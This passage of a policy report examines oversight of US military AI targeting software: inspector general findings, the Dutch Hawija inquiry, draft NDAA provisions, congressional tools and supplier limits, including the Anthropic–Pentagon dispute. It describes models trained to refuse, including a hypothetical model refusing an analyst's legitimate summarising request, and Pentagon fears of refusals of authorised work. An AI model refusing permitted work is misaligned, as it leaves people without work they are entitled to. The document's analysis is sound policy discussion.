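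The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten to one. The centre has the most relevant expertise, but two defence officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents, including Minab, the most important case.

The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, disagreed, saying that the department had appointed the senior official the law calls for and that the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, but said the centre and the policy were under review. The inspector general responded that the law requires the official to oversee a working policy, not just hold the post, and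 left both recommendations open.

The inspector general sent the draft report to the department on 30 September 2025, five months before the attack on Minab, and Colby replied on 11 December. Senior officials therefore knew from the draft, before they planned the opening strikes, that the programme had lost people and tools. The public and most of Congress could not read the warning until May.

Critics disagree about how far to trust the report. The Intercept (2026) reports that Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the centre until the department pushed him out, called it a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security questions the new inspector general's independence because of his earlier ties to the administration. The published text gives some reason to trust it, since it criticises the department on the main points and rejects objections for which the Joint Staff supplied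 no new evidence. It also shows the limits of the office. Policy officials refused to let the inspectors watch a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress, and the inspector general could only note the refusals and publish the report.

### The Dutch commission on Hawija

The Netherlands tried a more independent form of inquiry after an air strike in Iraq. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the town of Hawija. The explosives inside caused a far larger blast than planners had expected, wrecking the surrounding neighbourhood and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch public did not learn that its air force was responsible until October 2019, when the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS reported it. The government then appointed a commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, which reported in January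 2025.

The commission could read classified Dutch files and question Dutch officers and officials. It established that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence it could not properly check, that the defence ministry had not investigated the civilian deaths adequately, and that parliament had received poor information. An internal military inquiry would probably not have criticised its own minister so openly.

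But a commission appointed by a minister, unlike a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, cannot compel witnesses, and this one had no authority over the Americans who had supplied the intelligence. It also could not establish the exact number of dead almost ten years later. AI is not known to have played any part in Hawija, but an ally that bombs a target nominated through Maven would face the same difficulty, because it would be answerable for the deaths while the data and the model stayed in another country. Before joining such a campaign, a government could insist on receiving the decision record for every target its own aircraft attack.

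The commission also had to work without video of the attack, because the ministry believed it no longer had any. In March 2025, about two months after the report came out, the ministry told parliament that it had found footage.

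## Setting limits through legislation, budgets and hearings

A defence ministry can choose to test targeting software, keep decision records and investigate deaths, but it can stop just as easily. A legislature can make these duties compulsory and refuse to pay for systems whose users neglect them. In 2026 the US Congress made one of its first serious attempts to do this for military AI. By early December it had questioned officials and drafted several sets of rules, but none of these rules had become law.

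Congress's main tool for setting limits on military AI is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. Congress provides the money in separate appropriations acts. In May and June 2026, shortly before the Senate Armed Services Committee settled its version of the NDAA, senators introduced six bills on military AI. Just Security compared them and found that the committee appeared to have drawn on most or all of them.

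### What the Senate bills would require

Nearly all the bills would require a person to keep authority over the use of force. Adam Schiff's bill, the most specific about who that is, would designate a commander for each engagement, or class of engagements, answerable under military and international law. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review, but a target that the software wrongly marks with 92% confidence would not trigger that review. None of the bills states how much time or information a reviewer needs.

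Most of the bills require commanders and operators to learn what a system can and cannot do. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) also requires certification in working alongside machines and retraining after software updates. Kelly and Tom Cotton, the only Republican among the named sponsors, also proposed that the Pentagon study how AI affects its users' skills. But the bills do not explain how training should counter automation bias, and the experiments described earlier suggest that a little familiarity with AI can make people defer to it more.

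Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring a test of civilian protection. It calls for trials with a realistic civilian presence, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses, so it would cover the fast-track programmes that worried the Government Accountability Office. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon's testing office to certify weapons before fielding, but only those that can select and engage targets without human supervision, so Maven would not need certification. The office would also need many more people to do this work after its staff cuts in 2025.

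Kelly's provisions on records are among the most useful for an investigator. Systems would have to keep "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", but only "to the maximum extent practicable". This covers much of a minimum decision record. A central repository, modelled on aviation safety reporting, would collect accidents and near misses, including cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent but nobody attacked it. Operators could report concerns about a system without fear of reprisal. However, few of the bills specifically require anyone to report civilian harm.

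Elissa Slotkin's bill is almost entirely prohibitions. It would bar AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, from tracking or targeting people in the United States, and from using lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system made no more errors than a trained human operator. Chris Coons and Jack Reed would instead exempt some weapons that the secretary considers safer and more reliable than the alternatives, as long as a person supervises them continuously and Congress does not object. Gillibrand would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about certain uses.

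The committee adopted Slotkin's three bans but dropped her waiver. Dropping the waiver makes the ban on autonomous force firmer, but it also seems to remove the comparison with human error rates that the waiver required. None of the bans applies to ordinary decision-support software.

### "Ultimate human responsibility" and the House text

Section 1647 of the Senate committee's bill requires autonomous weapons and other military AI used in targeting to be designed and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill defines this as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", to ensure compliance with US and international law, and to "understand the operational context of the weapon system".

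An inspector could test this wording more easily than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the operator either can or cannot stop the weapon, and a trainer can examine what the operator understands. But the wording suits weapons better than software such as Maven, which does not itself use force. A reviewer who can decline a target nomination arguably already has the power to intervene, even if the review lasts 20 seconds. The requirement to understand the context is more demanding, but it refers to the context of the weapon system, and a government lawyer could argue that this does not cover the evidence about a particular target.

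Section 1647 would also require the Pentagon to sort systems into two tiers according to the "appropriate level of human judgment" each needs. This reuses the old standard, although the department would at least have to record which level it chose. A companion provision, section 1653, would require regulations that keep every use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

The House took a different approach in Section 1524 of its bill, which would order an update of Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes committee wording that lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (the choice of munition) and recommendations to engage. Bryan Clark of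 the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change" because the directive has so far dealt with weapons.

The House text would apply to much more of what Maven does, but it sets fewer requirements. The policy update must address human responsibility, audit trails, testing, training and human intervention, but the Pentagon would decide what to require for each. A secretary who disliked the idea could comply by issuing a vague policy. Negotiators could get a better law by applying the Senate's requirements to the House's list of software.

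### One nomination under both texts

Suppose that targeting software links five phones to an armed group and detects them at the same building for several nights. It marks the building as a command post, but the building is a guesthouse for lorry drivers, and the phones belong to drivers who deliver to shops near the group's offices. The software includes the building among 900 nominations for the next day. Another tool recommends a bomb and estimates no civilian deaths, because the cameras recorded only in daytime. A reviewer approves the nomination after two minutes, a commander authorises the strike, and 14 drivers die. Analysts later see that the roof has collapsed and record the strike as a success.

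| Stage | Senate section 1647 | House section 1524 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones linked to the guesthouse | Applies if the Pentagon treats the tool as AI used in targeting | Applies, since this is target development |
| 900 nominations in a day | No limit on pace | No limit on pace |
| Bomb proposed and deaths estimated | Reviews must account for risks to "nontargets" | Applies, since this is weaponeering |
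| Two-minute review | Reviewer must have training and be able to refuse | Policy must address human intervention, in terms the Pentagon chooses |
| Strike recorded as a success | A repository collects system failures | An audit trail should exist, but nothing requires a search for the dead |

The mistake occurs in the first row, which the House text is more likely to cover because it names target development. Under the Senate text, the department could concentrate its checks on the final approval, when the reviewer sees a label and a map but never learns about the phones. A traceable record of the inference could help an investigator find the cause later, but it would save the drivers only if somebody examined it before the strike.

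Neither text limits the number of nominations. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the US reportedly selected ten times as many targets as it could process before it had Maven. A statute could address this without capping targets by requiring the command to tell Congress whenever the average review time fell below a stated minimum, and to explain which targets justified the speed.

The last row shows the most serious omission. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills it compared covers the military's response when AI contributes to civilian harm, such as investigations after a strike. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep a civilian-harm office, but does not connect that office to the AI provisions. The software in the example worked as its makers intended, so a unit might not report a system failure. A short clause could require an assessment, including of what the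 software contributed, whenever a credible report of civilian deaths follows a software-assisted strike.

The proposals also concentrate on the law of armed conflict. According to Just Security, US forces have killed more than 200 civilians outside any armed conflict, in strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. If the same software proposed a boat there as a target, human rights law would govern the decision, and the bills largely do not address that situation.

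### The case against detailed statutory limits

Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports legislative oversight of AI in target planning. But he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that excessive controls could lead to missed opportunities, and that the challenge would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improved.

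Officers can support this objection to statutory limits with examples. A minimum of 30 minutes for each review might suit a flat in a crowded building but would be too long for a launcher about to fire. An enemy who knew the rule could plan its movements around it. A required error rate could force troops to keep using an inferior tool while a better one awaited certification. Congress also changes the law slowly. It normally passes the NDAA once a year, whereas suppliers may update a model every week.

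These are good reasons to put most technical thresholds in regulations rather than in a statute, but much weaker reasons to leave out duties to test, keep records and report, which do not become obsolete with each new model. Congress can also exempt cases that require a response within seconds. Kelly's bill exempts systems that intercept incoming threats, provided that human supervision remains part of their design. Legislators can set an expiry date for limits that may become outdated, so that they have to reconsider them.

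Part of the disagreement is political. The US military tends to resist restrictions on the pace or scale of operations, and speed is one of the main benefits it gets from the software. Commanders can explain how a slower campaign would harm their troops, but elected politicians should also have a say in whether that harm is acceptable.

### The state of the act in early December 2026

The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) described the vote as largely party-line. The Senate committee had approved its own version, S. 4784, by 18 votes to 9, but a motion to begin debating it in the Senate failed on 14 July, when it received 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against. By mid-November the Senate had not returned to the bill and staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating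 a compromise, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Senators outside the committee have therefore had no chance to amend section 1647 or vote on it.

On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step on a shell bill, an empty bill into which leaders can later insert an agreed text. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that it would carry temporary government funding and possibly the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Thune said the NDAA had come together well enough to pass if there was a bill to carry it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that leaders had also approved attaching three measures on chip exports to the defence package, and that people familiar with the talks expected the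 package's text within days.

No final text had appeared by then, so the public could not tell whether section 1647, section 1524 or neither had survived. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. If Congress does not enact the NDAA before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress must start again. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century.

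The legislation could fail because of a dispute over the war with Iran, not AI. A group of Democratic senators led by Tammy Duckworth wanted to ban spending on offensive operations against Iran, and Republicans wanted money to replace munitions. Whatever the merits of the rules on targeting software, their passage could depend on a deal between the two parties.

### Letters and hearings

Members of Congress can question the Pentagon without passing a law. In March 2026, more than 120 House members wrote to the department about the strikes on Iran, including AI's role in them. No public answer had appeared by early December. Such a letter has no legal force. A committee can compel officials to testify and hand over documents, but the majority party decides whether to use that power.

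The congressional human rights commission that took evidence in September has less leverage because it cannot amend a bill or withhold money. Outside witnesses at its hearing offered useful warnings and proposals, including Amanda Klasing's idea of reporting AI's contribution to civilian casualties, but they could not reveal what a reviewer in the Iran campaign had seen on screen.

Congress can ask commanders for precise answers, which are more useful than general assurances such as Pete Hegseth's. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation, a figure outsiders could compare with Airwars' count of incidents.

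Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, a piece published the day before the midterm elections, propose questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Officials find it easy to answer a broad question with a statement of principle. A member who wants evidence should ask for a number, a date or a document, for example:

- How many nominations did reviewers receive in the first week of the Iran campaign, and how many did they refuse?
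- What was the median time for which a reviewer had a file open?
- Which version of the software produced the nominations, and when did lawyers last review it?
- In how many civilian harm assessments did staff examine the software's contribution?
- Who can suspend the software during a campaign, and has anyone done so?

The department could give some of these answers in a closed session. The member could still say publicly what the committee had asked about and whether the department had replied. If officials say that nobody recorded the review times, the committee will know that the force cannot show how carefully its reviewers worked, and the next bill can require the force to record them.

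### Conditions on money

Congress can also withhold part of a department's budget until the department meets a condition. The Senate committee uses this method for much smaller matters than targeting. Its bill, whose contents appear in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress receives a briefing on a laboratory project. Another section would withhold funds until the Pentagon reports on and revises its fast route for buying software.

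Congress often targets travel budgets because a cut inconveniences senior officials without taking equipment from troops. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the committees received unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could use the same method to obtain review times and refusal counts for Maven. If that failed, it could withhold money for new Maven features while continuing to pay for the existing service. A threat to cut all of Maven's funding would be weak because members would hesitate to switch off such a widely used platform during a war.

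These conditions work best when Congress has to renew the funding every year. The Trump administration wanted to pass $350 billion of its fiscal 2027 defence request through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. That sum included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon argued that large one-time investments needed the flexibility. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated", and their Senate counterparts moved nearly $69 billion of it into the annual bill. They mainly wanted stable funding and proper procedure, but annual funding would also give Congress a regular chance to ask what the software had done.

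Congress restrains the Pentagon much more crudely when it fails to agree on a budget. Under the temporary funding law in force until 11 December, the department generally could not start new programmes. Such a law treats a dangerous new targeting model and an overdue safety improvement alike, and it lets existing systems continue roughly as before.

### When the executive does not comply

The strength of a statutory duty depends on what happens when officials ignore it. The Pentagon missed Congress's deadline for a report on cuts to its own testing office, and it rejected its inspector general's warning about the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. A federal judge ruled that Trump broke the law when he dismissed inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she did not reinstate them.

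A government can also comply with a limit in name only, by defining its actions so that the limit does not cover them. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, dismissed the proposed ban on funding offensive operations against Iran as "a fiction" because the administration classified everything it did there as defensive, according to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026). Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran* reports that Coons, a Democrat, also doubted how binding a limit would be, citing the president's constitutional power to defend the nation. Presidents of both parties have signed defence acts while announcing that, as commander in chief, they would not consider themselves bound by some provisions.

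Congress can respond by issuing subpoenas, delaying nominations and cutting other parts of the budget. It can also sue, although judges are often reluctant to settle disputes between the other two branches. Officials who spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend may be prosecuted, but only by the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

Careful drafting can avoid some of these fights. If a law automatically withholds money until a report arrives, legislators do not need to pass a second bill, which the president could veto. Definitions should depend on facts that an auditor can observe. A rule covering "any software whose output appears in a target file" would be harder to evade than one covering software that exercises "autonomy". Similarly, a limit on strikes inside Iran would be harder to evade than one on "offensive" strikes.

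### What the new majority could change

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027. They hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting independents who vote with them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The change gives them the committee chairs and the power to choose hearings and issue subpoenas. Jack Reed, whose bill with Coons contributed to section 1647, is in line to lead the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith, his expected counterpart in the House, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a revived subcommittee for investigations. They could use subpoenas to pursue questions that the Pentagon could leave unanswered when the minority sent them in a letter. The two committees will also write the act for fiscal 2028, starting with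 the budget request due in February.

The Senate can also use its power over appointments to set limits. On 3 December the Pentagon published a timetable for a new autonomous warfare command, which includes choosing a leader for the president to nominate by early January, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The department also wants Congress to give the command special purchasing powers. Senators could ask the nominee for commitments on testing and records before they vote, and could attach conditions to those purchasing powers.

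The new majority still cannot pass laws alone. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 senators, so on the December count Democrats would need at least four Republicans to get most bills to the president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach that threshold. Some Republicans may support particular measures. Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the Iran war, called Duckworth's proposal sensible.

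Investigations of targeting software will also have to compete with others for committees' attention. Democrats have promised investigations into subjects including AI companies, data centres, chip exports, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Subpoenas can also obtain only existing records. If Central Command did not log how long its reviewers spent on each target in the first days of the Iran war, the new chairs will have to rely on the reviewers' memories.

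## Limits set by the companies that supply the systems

In early 2026, while Congress was still drafting its rules, some of the most specific limits on American military AI were in a supplier's contract. Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using its Claude language models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon refused to let a company set such limits. By autumn, two courts had ruled on its response, though accounts differ on whether that response was retaliation or self-protection. A supplier is outside the chain of command, but it is a poor overseer because the military it would have to check is also its customer.

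### How a supplier can restrict use

Suppliers usually set limits through a usage policy, a list of rules that the customer accepts along with the product. The policy works only if somebody notices a breach and the supplier is willing to sue or end the contract.

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals work without anyone monitoring how the model is used, but they can block legitimate work. The model may refuse to summarize intercepted messages about a planned poisoning for an analyst because the request resembles one a poisoner would make.

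Monitoring software can flag or block suspicious requests as they arrive. A supplier can at least see who is using the product, and how much, when it runs in the supplier's own data centre, but may see nothing when it runs on a classified network. The supplier can also withdraw the service or decline to provide the next version, though this ends every legitimate use as well.

Anthropic had very little control over Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technically. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. The company also could not read the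 prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was running.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. The protest had much more effect on which companies built Maven than on how the system developed, because the Pentagon continued the work with Palantir and others.

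Google dropped both commitments in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share democratic values should help protect national security. Google could make this change by editing a web page, whereas repealing a law against the same uses would have required a public vote.

Google's employees have lost influence. In April 2024 the company dismissed dozens of them after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government.

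### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, kept a vast store of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, much of it in the Netherlands. Some sources said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

Three months earlier, Microsoft had said that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people there, and that the company could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the report, it opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

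The reviewers looked at Microsoft's business records, such as accounts and internal messages. They did not open the customer's files, because the company promises not to. The records confirmed parts of the report, including the use of Dutch storage and of AI services. Microsoft could therefore see how much the unit bought and where it kept its data, but not whose voices were on the recordings. Smith credited the Guardian with information the company could not have obtained itself. The privacy promise is sensible, since a cloud company that read customers' files to check their conduct would create a surveillance problem of its own.

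The effect on Palestinians is unclear. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cyber security. Employees had campaigned against the military contracts for over a year, and Microsoft dismissed several, including some who had occupied Smith's office. Their pressure probably made the story harder to ignore. The Guardian said its evidence came from leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli military intelligence.

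Customers can negotiate contracts that forbid suppliers from withdrawing access. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that the Nimbus agreement forbids Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's existing policy already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two prohibitions.

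Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency can buy location records from a data broker, and a language model could help turn millions of them into files on individuals.

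The two limits were narrower than the publicity about them suggests. As the court papers describe them, neither seems to cover decision-support software that proposes targets for a person to approve, even if that person reviews each one for only 20 seconds. Claude's reported work on the Maven platform was of this kind. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, so everyone else had only the protections of ordinary law. Even if Anthropic had won the argument completely, the school in Minab could still have been put on a target list in the same way.

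The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law, not vendors, decide what the armed forces may do. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

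Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered, more than once, to help the department move to another supplier.

### The supply chain risk designation

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then accused the company in a post of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. The war with Iran began the next day. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) summarises a CNBC report that the military kept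 using Anthropic's models to support its operations.

The formal designation followed in early March. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons for it in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

The department later stopped arguing that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. The "approval role" turned out to be based on Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said the company's leaders told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If his account is correct, this was a bad offer. No commander should have to telephone a company during an attack, and a fixed prohibition would have been easier to plan around than one with exceptions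 the company could grant or refuse. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the record does not show what the executive had asked. On 4 March, two days after signing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

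The law Hegseth used requires him to tell Congress about such a designation and to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He wrote to the committees, but his letters did not describe any alternatives he had considered, so the committees could not have judged from them whether ending the contract would have been enough.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department broke with Anthropic. According to extracts OpenAI published, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI said it had added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

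The first of these limits depends on the department's own policy. If the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 lowers the requirements for human control, OpenAI's limit may weaken too, even though the contract stays the same. Anthropic's version would not have changed with the directive.

OpenAI also said that it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep staff with security clearances involved. Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked message to employees. If OpenAI's description is accurate, however, it may have kept more practical control than Anthropic ever had, despite conceding more in its contract than Anthropic was willing to. The public can't check this because neither party has released the whole contract.

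### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue twice because the department had used two laws. It filed one case in the federal district court in San Francisco and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue, section 3252 of the statutes on the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Her order leaves the department free to choose its suppliers, but she objected to the added penalties, above all the ban on contractors doing any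 business with Anthropic. The Justice Department had retreated from that ban, telling the court that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued in April during a war, refused to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the department's AI supply.

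On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute before it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned in three steps, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises them:

1. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing some tasks.
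2. Training of this kind manipulates the product's design and operation.
3. The statute asks what a supplier does to a product and does not require a bad motive.

The federal court's majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse work the department considered authorised. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges relied on the company's role in training the model, the possibility of updates and earlier refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved those refusals.

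The rulings conflict partly because the two statutes are worded differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco decision. But the difference in wording does not explain why one court found unconstitutional retaliation and the other did not.

The second step of Katsas's reasoning is the most far-reaching, because every developer of a commercial language model trains it to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. The secretary can choose which of the companies covered by the definition to designate, so a supplier will feel safer keeping quiet about its restrictions than explaining them. Frazier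 (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. Until there is one, the department may keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in work for the department. This ruling does not require other federal agencies to do the same.

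Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. According to the court record, the limits were much narrower by early 2026, so he may have been referring to older or commercial terms.

### Memorandum 11

While the cases were pending, the president made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can do any of the following to an AI system that American personnel depend on:

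- prevent its use;
- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The text of the new rule does not mention usage policies. A clause that the supplier cannot technically enforce may not count as a "capability to prevent use", so this section alone might have allowed Anthropic's two limits. Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" would still have ruled them out. A remote switch clearly breaches the new rule. Safety software that blocks requests probably does too if the supplier controls it, which puts the arrangement OpenAI described in doubt. Refusals trained into a model are harder to classify, since the government can know about them and approve them when it accepts the product.

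Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This requirement extends to subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires the relationship, and must report the waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress.

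The memorandum does set some limits on the government. It forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech, requires testing, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls this lip service. That is a harsh reading, but the memorandum gives no outside body a role in enforcing these limits and creates no right that a person could enforce in court. The administration also removed existing public limits while telling suppliers not to rely on private ones. It rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and the guidance issued under it, which had prohibited certain uses of AI and required agencies to list their riskiest systems. A new governance policy was due within 90 days, along with a classified annex.

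### Whether companies should set limits at all

Critics of supplier limits object first that they are undemocratic. Voters can remove a president and, through Congress, cut off a war's funding, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic or Microsoft. A company can change its terms when its owners or its market change, as Google did, and its officers will not be there when a model refuses a request during an operation. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of something the forces rely on.

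This argument is persuasive against remote switches and exceptions by telephone, but much weaker against a limit that both sides know about before they sign. A company that declines to sell a product for some purpose does not govern the use of force, because the government can buy elsewhere, build its own or pass a law. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government can simply not buy the model if it does not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This reply would be weaker if only one or two companies could supply a capability, since their terms would then act like legislation. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors suggests that the Pentagon was not in that position.

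The danger to troops is real but manageable. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, and the approved version does not change by itself. They can check for refusals during testing, keep the previous version available and hold contracts with several suppliers, in line with the aim of Memorandum 11.

Defenders of supplier limits reply that the government's phrase "all lawful uses" sets few limits where there is little law. No American statute sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or an error rate for the software that proposes it. The overseers who might write such rules often cannot see the systems. A contract may therefore contain the only written prohibition that anyone outside the government can enforce. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired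 senior officers.

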